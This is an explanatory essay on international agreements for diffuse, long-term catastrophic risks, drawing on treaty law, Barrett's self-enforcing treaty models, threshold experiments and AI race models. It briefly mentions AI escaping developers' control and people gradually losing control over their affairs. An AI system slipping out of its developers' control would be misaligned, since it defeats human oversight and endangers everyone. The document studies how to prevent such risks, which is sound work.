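# Designing international agreements for diffuse, long-term global catastrophic risks, including AI

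## What makes a global catastrophic risk diffuse and long-term?

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that would do very severe harm across most of the world. The United States Congress added the term to the U.S. Code in December 2022, for events bad enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include natural hazards (asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes), nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change and the accidental or deliberate misuse of new technologies. Congress kept a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that would end in human extinction. For a sense of scale, COVID-19 led to about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and people who study global catastrophic risks are mostly concerned with worse events.

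The same law ordered an assessment of the dangers it names, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, in which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) concluded that the overall risk has been growing and will probably keep growing over the next decade. Human activity is causing that growth, not asteroids or supervolcanoes, and people can in principle agree to change what they do. Because no government rules the whole world, this usually requires an agreement between states. States find agreement hardest when the harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread across so many countries, people or years that each bears only a small part of the harm any one actor causes.

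Economists have three terms for the difficulty. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, when a household burns damp wood to save on heating, its neighbours breathe the smoke. A public good is one that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others, like street lighting. A global public good has these properties across much of the world. The eradication of smallpox is one, because it protects children in every country, whatever that country paid towards the campaign. Free-riding means benefiting from protection that others pay for without contributing. Protection from global catastrophe is mostly a global public good, so every state has some temptation to free-ride on it.

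The damage one free-rider does depends on the type of public good. Screening mail-order DNA for dangerous sequences is only as effective as it is in the country with the weakest rules, because an attacker can place the order there. A new antibiotic needs only one successful laboratory, so it matters little to the result if other countries don't contribute.

### Harm across borders and harm across time

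Risks are often both diffuse and long-term, as climate change is, but the two terms describe different problems. A pandemic is diffuse because it can cross every border within weeks, but most of the people it kills were alive when it began. A leaking store of radioactive waste might poison a single valley for centuries without affecting neighboring countries, which would make it a long-term problem but not a diffuse one.

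In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Gardiner (2006) separates the diffuse part of the climate problem from the long-term part. Even if every country faithfully looked after its citizens, including those not yet born, climate change would be a hard problem, because emissions from anywhere affect the climate everywhere, a vast number of people and institutions cause them, and no effective authority stands above the states. Each country would like the others to cut emissions while it keeps emitting. If governments instead favour people alive today, there is a second problem as well. The present generation gets the cheap energy and later ones get most of the damage, and each new generation faces the same temptation once it comes to power.

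The delay between carbon emissions and their full effects is long for physical reasons. Gardiner relies on work by the climate scientist David Archer, whose models project that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years, and about 7 percent after a hundred thousand. Some effects, such as rising seas, also take a very long time to develop fully. Voters therefore see little connection between this year's emissions and this year's weather, and the effects last much longer than a politician's career.

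Gardiner thinks a risk's spread over time is a worse problem than its spread across countries, because generations can't meet, bargain or merge into a single actor as countries can. This matters for treaties because people not yet born can't take part in the negotiations.

The causes of a risk, like its harms, can be scattered or concentrated, and this matters as much for an agreement as where the harm lands. Almost everyone on Earth contributes to climate change, while only nine states have nuclear weapons.

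### Five risks compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to build an AI model.

| Risk | Who causes it | Who suffers | Delay before harm | Reversible? | How visible the cause is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Makers and users of a limited set of industrial chemicals | Everyone, through stronger ultraviolet light | Years to decades | Yes, over several decades | High: scientists can measure the chemicals in the air |
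| Climate change | Nearly everyone, rich countries most | Everyone, poor countries most | Decades to centuries | Barely, on any human timescale | Mixed: emissions are measurable, but their link to a given harm is hard to see |
| Nuclear war | Leaders of nine armed states | The countries at war, then possibly billions elsewhere | Minutes to hours; years for indirect effects | No, though states can cut arsenals beforehand | High for a launch, low for stored warheads |
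| Pandemics | Nature, human encroachment on habitats, laboratory accidents, attackers | Nearly everyone, unevenly | Weeks to months | In part: outbreaks end, but the pathogen may stay | Mixed: the outbreak is plain, its origin often disputed |
| Advanced AI | A few firms in two states, and people who misuse their systems | Possibly everyone, the developers included | Unknown, possibly months or years | Only while developers keep control of the system | Mixed: large data centres are easy to spot, a model's abilities and aims are not |

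Ozone depletion is the only one of the five dangers that states have largely put right, but many of the people who negotiated the solution will not live to see full recovery. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the projection in the 2022 scientific assessment that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. Progress is hard to see from year to year. In November 2026, NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reported that weather had increased ozone loss that year but that the long-term recovery remained on track.

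The global catastrophic risk from climate change comes from unlikely, extreme warming. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They see potentially catastrophic global outcomes above 4°C, which they give a less than 1 percent chance. A government could therefore take a moderate forecast seriously and still ignore most of the global catastrophic risk.

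Nuclear war is hardly a long-term risk, because the harm follows soon after its cause. A few leaders can raise or lower the danger in a day. Perhaps for that reason, nobody can usefully estimate its probability. Willis and colleagues report that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

Advanced AI fits the description "diffuse and long-term" badly. Its harms may be worldwide, but frontier development is concentrated in a few firms and two states, the United States and China, and harm could come soon, within the terms of leaders now in office. Those two governments could do a great deal to limit frontier AI by themselves, whereas limiting fossil fuels means persuading 190 governments to give up something their whole economies run on. And since a disaster would probably strike the developers' own countries too, less of the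 harm falls on outsiders than it does with a coal plant. The main obstacle is rivalry, because each side fears what the other would gain by carrying on alone. That resembles an arms race more than it resembles pollution, so some lessons from the pollution treaties probably won't transfer.

AI risk is partly diffuse and long-term. Willis and colleagues describe slower harms, in which AI destabilises social, economic and political systems, or people gradually lose control over their own affairs. Many actors would contribute to such harm, and it would have no obvious date. Willis and colleagues also expect AI to make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. The number of states that matter may also grow if cheaper computing lets more developers build what only a handful can build today.

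AI was also the only one of the six hazards for which they listed no ways to respond and recover afterwards. They marked that entry as not applicable because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling from which to estimate the risk. That was in 2024, and the technology has advanced a lot since. But if nobody can plan the recovery, nearly all the measures in an agreement on AI have to take effect before a catastrophe.

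### The tragedy of the uncommons

Free-riding is one reason why governments do too little. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has proposed another in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016). The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which many users of a shared pasture or fishery each gain by taking more and together ruin it. Societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn from experience to act together, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge's summary of a public lecture by Wiener, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. But they cannot learn this way from a disaster that has never happened.

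Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, an essay on the dangers of space travel, set out three mechanisms that lead people to neglect such risks. The first is the availability heuristic, by which people judge a danger partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, holds that this habit makes some risks stand out whatever their real size. It also makes people overlook events that no one remembers. The second mechanism is numbing: compassion fades as the number of victims grows, so a billion deaths may move people less than the death of one identifiable person. The third is weak deterrence. The threat of lawsuits, prison or higher insurance premiums loses its force if the disaster would destroy both the culprit's assets and the courts. Politics adds to the neglect,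 because officials answer to voters who have these habits, and a minister who prevents an unprecedented disaster has no visible result to justify the spending.

Wiener and Hamilton give an example from 1969. Public health agencies had pressed NASA to quarantine the returning crew of Apollo 11, in case the Moon harboured microbes that could harm life on Earth. After splashdown the cabin was growing hot and the sea was rough, so the recovery team opened the hatch, which let the capsule's air out. The team gave more weight to the discomfort of three famous men than to a tiny chance of a planetary disaster, as most people would have.

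On this argument, policy should rely on foresight rather than trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to correct it. Wiener and Hamilton caution that a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. For example, a settlement on Mars might hedge against disaster on Earth but also bring something harmful back.

However, governments do not neglect all rare disasters. No one has witnessed the impact of a large asteroid, and Willis and colleagues estimate that one with global consequences occurs roughly once in ten million years. Yet NASA struck an asteroid in 2022 to test whether it could deflect one, a European mission is studying the result, and China is preparing its own test. Governments still do too little about climate change, even though floods and heatwaves keep it constantly in view. Money and interests explain this contrast better than memory of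 past disasters does, since asteroid defence is cheap and threatens no industry.

Wiener's view can be partly defended. Asteroids are not wholly outside experience, because smaller impacts do occur, and the one over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 injured about 1,500 people. Wiener and Hamilton also point out that no worldwide body yet exists to decide on a deflection. Still, the objection seems right about the limits of the theory. Psychology helps to explain why an unprecedented danger reaches the agenda late. But a vivid warning will not change who pays and who gains, which probably matter more once the danger is on the agenda.

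### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding in international law. Its name matters little, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* also has entries for agreements, conventions, charters and protocols. Governments first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which does not bind them to its substance. The glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the formal act that fixes the treaty's form and content.

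States usually sign the treaty next. For most important treaties, signing shows that a state intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve, and presidents have signed treaties that the Senate never approved. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

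Even then, the treaty may not take effect immediately, because most texts set a condition for entry into force, commonly a fixed number of ratifications and a short delay. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *Key definitions* (2022), the treaty enters into force for the states that consented. A state that stays out has no obligations under it, which causes most of the trouble with global risks. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, adopted in September 1987, is among the few treaties that every state has ratified.

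States can also withdraw from many treaties after a notice period, which is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

A state that has ratified a treaty and not withdrawn is legally bound to carry it out, but there is no world police force to make it comply. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* explains that scholars of international relations call this condition "anarchy", meaning only that no authority stands above states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the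 two leading AI powers, can veto them.

In *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review, Regulatory Institute founder Manfred Kohler proposes a treaty whose members could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" against a member that refuses to counter an urgent existential risk. He concedes that existing international law stands in the way. As a fallback, he suggests adding a clause to agreements on trade and other subjects that would let states suspend their obligations towards a country that fails to act. A large power could begin introducing such clauses alone, though it would have to risk its own agreements. Kohler does not explain who would restrain that power if it were the one at fault.

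Soft law consists of declarations, standards and pledges that do not require ratification. Governments often choose it because it is not legally binding, but its provisions can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not meant to bind anyone, but the Samoa Ombudsman notes that its provisions have since become binding as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

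Hard law is not always stronger than soft law in practice. The Outer Space Treaty obliges its parties to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and the Earth, but it doesn't define "harmful" and sets no penalty. The detailed rules are soft law, written by a scientific committee called COSPAR. Wiener and Hamilton credit these rules with protecting the Earth so far, but doubt that this will last as the number of private companies grows. When the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in 2019, it spilled a secret cargo of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for long periods in a dormant state.

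## When will self-interested states keep an agreement that no one can enforce?

Since states can break a treaty, leave it or never join, the most important question is whether each does better inside it than outside. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) developed a theory of agreements that each party prefers to join and keep, although no higher authority can compel it to. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little better than no agreement at all. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett 2005, first published in 2003) applies the theory to ozone, whaling, acid rain and other cases, and gives information on more than three hundred treaties. Its practical lesson is that a treaty has to change what countries gain by complying, not just tell them what to do.

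In this theory, a group of members is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Both conditions depend on how the other members would respond. If they would carry on as before, leaving is tempting because the leaver keeps the protection without contributing to it. If they would cut back, the leaver loses some protection, but so do the remaining members. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, compares this response to a carrot and a stick because members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

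### Ten countries and one costly action

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a version of the theory simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose ten identical countries each choose whether to act against a common danger. Acting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country acts alone, since it would lose 2.5. If all ten act, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 3.5, so each gains 6.5 and the world gains 65.

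Suppose some of these countries sign a treaty whose members decide jointly whether to act, and reconsider if one leaves. Three members would each pay 3.5 to get 3, so they do nothing. Four members would each get 4, a gain of 0.5, so they act. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would stop acting and it would lose its 0.5. A fifth country doesn't want to join, because it gets 4 without paying if it stays out, but would get 5 and pay 3.5 if it joined, a gain of only 1.5. The treaty therefore settles at four members. Each action brings the world 10 at a cost of 3.5, so the total gain is four times 6.5, or 26.

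In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each country. If the benefit rises from 1 to 2, that number falls from four to two.

| Benefit to each country from one action | Stable number of members | Total gain | Gain if all ten acted | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
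| 2 | 2 | 33 | 165 | 20% |

All ten countries cooperate only when there is almost nothing to gain. At a benefit of 0.36, the treaty needs every member, so it collapses if any country leaves. At a benefit of 2, any two countries find it worthwhile to continue without the rest, so the other eight know they can leave without ending the treaty. Barrett finds that treaties achieve the smallest share of the possible gains when those gains are largest. Doubling the benefit from 1 to 2 raises the total gain from the treaty by only 7, while the gain that countries forgo grows from 39 to 132.

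The pattern stops once each country's own benefit from acting exceeds its cost, because every country will then act without a treaty. Barrett thinks this was true of ozone for the industrial countries, each of which gained so much from banning the harmful chemicals that it would have wanted to do so even if no other country did. Cooperation is hard when action is well worth the cost for the world but not for any single country.

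The number of countries that will cooperate in a model depends on its assumptions. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the field, gives an example in which countries choose how much to cut their emissions, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. At most three countries cooperate in this example, whatever the particular costs and benefits. Yet nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change. Either large treaties require very little, or the simple models leave out something that keeps countries cooperating.

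### Repeated dealings

The worked example treats cooperation as a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. A country that cheats this year can expect others to retaliate next year. Game theorists have shown that among patient players this threat can support full cooperation in a group of any size. For example, all ten countries could agree to act every year, and to stop for good if any one of them fails to act. A country that cheated would then get 9 instead of 6.5 for one year, and nothing after that.

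Barrett objects that diplomats can always meet again. Stopping for good would hurt the nine innocent countries too, so after an offence they would agree to start afresh. A country tempted to cheat can foresee this. Barrett therefore looks for punishments that the other countries would still want to carry out when the time came. The best available is Getting-Even, a rule under which a country that has skipped one round must act in the next while the others rest. The offender's action gives each of the nine 1 in that round. If they forgave it at once and all ten acted, each would get 6.5, so they would forgive. In a group of four, forgiveness would bring each country only 0.5, so they would insist on the punishment. The largest group that can keep full cooperation going is again four, or two with a benefit of 2.

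Reciprocity works better where a government can punish one offender without giving up something it needs. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002 that the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election, and the United States lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The European Union could direct its threat at a single country, whereas a government that responds to another's pollution by polluting more hurts every country, including its own.

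Governments may also look further ahead than the example assumes, and fear that their own exit would lead others to leave. Harstad describes models in which countries can leave but not return, and each foresees the whole sequence of exits. By that reasoning, eight of the ten countries could stay in the agreement when the benefit is 1. A member would get 4.5 by staying but only 4 by leaving, because others would follow until four remained. Eight members would secure 52 of the possible 65. However, a group of four is also stable, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which group will form.

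### Unequal countries

Real countries differ in how much a danger would harm them and in what they can afford. Suppose one of the ten is especially exposed, and gains 4 instead of 1 each time any country acts. It will act with or without a treaty, and it will also gain by paying others to act. Acting leaves an ordinary country 2.5 worse off, so a payment of 3 would be enough to persuade it, and the exposed country would get 4 in return. It could bring in all nine others this way.

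In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett says that differences among countries help supply public goods. Harstad reports that differences in what countries want often make the stable group smaller, but payments can sometimes reverse this. Inequality probably helps only when the countries with the most at stake are also rich enough to pay.

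### Minimum participation

The ten countries could add a clause under which their treaty takes effect only once all ten have ratified it. This seems to eliminate free-riding, because any country that stays out keeps the treaty from taking effect and loses 6.5, so all ten should ratify.

But suppose nine ratify and the tenth refuses. Each of the nine gains 5.5 if they go ahead anyway and nothing if they stick to the clause, so the tenth can expect them to drop it. A minimum of four is more believable, because if only three countries ratified, they would prefer to stop. Barrett therefore reads the stable number as the minimum that a treaty can credibly require. He also notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses demand, which suggests to him that such clauses usually serve to help countries move together and seldom deter free-riders.

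Conditional offers have a poor record in climate diplomacy too. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted the same one. They refused, and the Community dropped the plan. Five years later, at the Kyoto climate talks, European officials offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the others did the same, but agreed to a target of 8 percent.

### Participation, compliance and depth

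A treaty's depth is how far its promises depart from what states would have done anyway. An effective treaty needs depth, wide participation and good compliance, and Barrett argues that trying to fix one of these usually moves the free-riding to another. Nearly every state has joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and all of them comply with it, but it doesn't require them to cut emissions.

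The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 percent. The United States declined to ratify it. Canada and Japan then refused to ratify unless they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils, so the treaty kept its members by accepting somewhat weaker cuts. Compliance was also poor. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and it withdrew in 2011.

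Scholars have long disagreed about why states keep most of the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes credited a general norm of keeping agreements, and thought treaties had little need for sanctions. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because they promise so little. Barrett examined this by assuming that every state always keeps its word. But the norm does not oblige states to join treaties, and in the worked example, which makes the same assumption, only four of the ten countries sign.

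Barrett also argues that a treaty that deters states from leaving will deter them from cheating too, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as it would outside the treaty. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation. When a country openly stays out, the others adjust their own efforts straight away, but a country that cheats secretly benefits from their full effort until they find out. Barrett's argument holds if everyone can see immediately who has acted. Harstad's point becomes stronger the longer a violation can stay hidden, and in his model, members who are less likely to detect cheating can sustain only smaller promises.

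If states can't have a treaty that is both broad and deep, they must choose between a few countries doing a lot and many doing a little. In Harstad's formula, the largest stable membership is 1 + 2/w, where w is the weight that the other members' interests carry in each member's pledge, and w is 1 if they count as much as the member's own. With full weight that is three countries, and with a weight of 0.1 it is twenty-one. Each of the twenty-one cuts its emissions as much as each of the three would have, because a tenth of the weight applies to ten times as many other members. The larger treaty therefore cuts total emissions by seven times as much.

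This advantage shrinks if only a few countries matter, or if some would join a demanding treaty anyway. Harstad suggests that the change from Kyoto's binding targets to Paris's voluntary pledges made sense because many more economies had become important by 2015, though he regards both designs as second best. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that full membership can also conceal free-riding. When every country with a stake negotiates by consensus, all may sign a treaty in which each promises too little.

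### Who has to take part

Twenty-one modest contributors are useful against climate change, where every tonne of emissions avoided helps, but much less useful against a danger that one careless country could unleash. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods into five classes according to whose effort determines the supply. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his scheme, and each class can be matched with a catastrophic risk.

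| Class | What supply depends on | A risk of this kind | Who must be in the agreement | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Impact of a large asteroid | One capable state, and others if they share the cost | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any state | A pandemic that an attacker starts with mail-order DNA | Every state where the attacker could place the order | Usually |
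| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Climate change | The large emitters | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Nuclear war | Every state able to do it | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | An outbreak that spreads because countries report cases in incompatible ways | Enough states to make a common standard worth using | No |

An asteroid is the easiest case, because one rich country may find it worthwhile to protect everyone. Even so, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book that is also titled *Why Cooperate?*, expects states to provide too little of this protection, since each capable state would rather another paid. Barrett puts geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, in the same class. The problem there may instead be that one state goes ahead while others object, and an agreement would have to settle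 whether anyone should act at all.

With a weakest-link good, the least capable state can matter as much as the most powerful. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods notes that eradicating smallpox may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help weak ones. A climate agreement, by contrast, can do without its smallest members. Anomaly mentions Monaco and Montenegro as countries whose emissions hardly matter.

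Coordination needs the least enforcement, because once enough countries use a standard, no country gains by using a different one. Barrett's examples include standards for measuring time and for oil tankers. An agreed format for reporting outbreaks would also need little enforcement, but a commitment to report them would need more, because a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists.

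Mutual restraint is harder, since each state may gain by doing what it wants the others to give up. The states must also agree that restraint is worthwhile. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when people disagree about whether such bans would be good.

Advanced AI falls into more than one class. In 2016, AI Impacts treated research on making AI safe as a single best effort, because one country's solution could protect everyone, and treated holding back from a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work) as mutual restraint. It considered a future in which governments led development, whereas firms lead it today. But the small number of leading states is an advantage in Barrett's model, where two countries can always sustain full cooperation, however large the gains. The United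 States and China might do so if each could see what the other was doing and cared only about its own safety, though their rivalry makes the second condition doubtful. A third capable state could also spoil the arrangement, because when the benefit is 2 in the worked example, two countries cooperate and a third prefers to stay out.

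## Does the prospect of catastrophe make cooperation easier?

In the example of the ten countries, each action brought the same modest benefit, so a country lost only a little by doing nothing. Some dangers have a threshold instead. An ice sheet can shrink slowly for a long time and then pass a point beyond which it keeps melting whatever anyone does. A fish stock can fall below the size it needs to recover. A country might be less tempted to free-ride if its own neglect could push the whole world past such a threshold.

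Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added the possibility of catastrophe to his theory of treaties. In his model, every country suffers a large extra loss if the world's total effort falls short of a threshold. He found that fear of catastrophe can make a treaty easy to keep, but usually only when countries know quite precisely where the threshold is.

### When everyone knows the threshold

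*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory with a game that shows why. Ten players start with €31 each. Each can buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earns each of the ten players 5 cents. Everyone loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. The table shows what one player ends up with.

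| One player's choice | The other nine buy 15 each | The other nine buy none |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 15 | €32.50 | €10.75 |
| Buys none | €22.75 | €16.00 |

If the other nine players do their share, a player who buys no chips ends up €9.75 worse off, because the shortfall triggers the loss. A player who contributes alone also does badly, so if players expect nothing of each other, no one will contribute. This is a coordination problem, like settling on a common standard. A treaty needs no sanctions because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. The treaty only has to identify the safe outcome and give each country reason to expect that the others will do their share.

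Students did worse in an earlier experiment, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player would keep €20 for certain, while if nobody paid, each would keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

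Barrett attributes this mainly to the players being unable to communicate under the rules. A later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, partly supports his explanation. Messages helped cooperative players keep cooperating, but committed free-riders ignored them.

He also argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. Suppose five players sign and the sixth refuses. The five could contribute €84 between them, leaving the outsider to pay the last €36. The outsider would pay because the €4 it had left would be no worse than what it could expect from the disaster. It would have kept €20 by signing. However, this assumes that the members can commit first. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the five would have to pay €24 each, and they would still prefer that to the disaster.

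Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, also find that countries facing a shared, known threshold for catastrophe can avoid crossing it, though only at the last minute.

### When nobody knows it

Now suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The group does best to buy 200 chips, or 20 each, at a cost of €11 per player. On average, one player would end up with these amounts:

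| One player's choice | The other nine buy 20 each | The other nine buy none |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 20 | €30.00 | €6.00 |
| Buys none | €37.00 | €16.00 |

When the threshold is uncertain, each player does better buying nothing than buying 20 chips, whatever the others do, yet all ten would be better off if everyone bought 20 than if nobody bought any. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150, the 150th chip saves each player €15. If it could be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5 cents that every chip earns, the buyer gains 20 cents from a chip that costs €1, even though the ten players together gain €2.

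Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, it still averages €15, so the first table doesn't change. Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as a real example. People knew when computers might fail, but not how badly.

Even slight uncertainty about the threshold can make cooperation much harder. Barrett worked through a case with twenty countries and a threshold of exactly 600 units of effort. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the world if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, and a treaty can rely on coordination if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 590 to 610, and the aim is to rule the catastrophe out, these minimum losses rise to 55 and 8,703. The world should make almost the same effort as before, but the loss needed to make each country do its part is about twenty times as large.

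A large enough loss would therefore restore coordination. In the game with the wide range, the loss would have to be €95 instead of €15. Governments might value the loss that highly if the danger were human extinction. But Barrett notes that a country that feared an effectively unlimited loss would put its economy on a war footing whether or not others joined in. No country has done that over climate change.

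### What the students did

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of their game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups per version. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
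|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | None |
| Both | 167 | 80 | None |

Both failures in the first version happened because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged. These groups proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had made proposals partly to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments endorsed a limit of 2°C but pledged cuts too small to meet it.

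The theory was too pessimistic about students who didn't know the threshold. It predicted that they would buy no chips, but their most common choice was to buy only the ten cheap ones.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. A €1 chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, plus €15 divided by the width, in chips, of the range of possible tipping points, so it pays for itself only if that range is narrower than about 16 chips.

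| Threshold | Predicted result | Result in ten groups | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Success | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Success | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Failure | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | One had a 7% chance | 18% |

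The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers probably share those sessions. The new evidence is in the middle three rows. Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That range is very wide, although the chip figures don't translate directly into a climate target because the tolerable range depends on the costs and the loss.

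### From students to states

The 2012 groups differed only in what was uncertain. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 succeeded, compared with none of the 20 that didn't. This is strong evidence about how people behave when they face these incentives, but much weaker evidence about whether states face them.

The students had identical roles in the game, knew the exact odds and played for a few tens of euros. They spent their own money to avoid a loss that they would suffer within the hour. A minister spends other people's money, often to avoid a loss that will fall on other people too. Ministers are also chosen to represent a country, which may matter. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports that people pick tougher bargainers than a random draw would. States also have tools the students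 lacked, such as payments, trade penalties and years of further talks. The experiments don't show how often real negotiations will fail, but they suggest that a frightening forecast will not be enough by itself to secure cooperation.

### Does AI have a threshold?

Nobody knows whether AI has a catastrophe threshold, or what unit would measure it. Training compute is the easiest quantity to count. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary, describes a possible shared reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. This tenfold band marks where governments would start to look closely, not where disaster would begin. Better algorithms would also lower any true threshold measured in compute, because developers could reach the same ability with less of it.

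AI also involves a prize for coming first, which Barrett's climate model does not include. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

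If capability also ranges from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Each team cuts safety a little to improve its chance of winning, until the added danger outweighs the advantage. The model has no threshold that would make any single cut obviously disastrous. Extra teams increase the danger when capabilities are unknown, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Information about capabilities also increases the danger, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

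Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In their model, two firms race to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either exceeds it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

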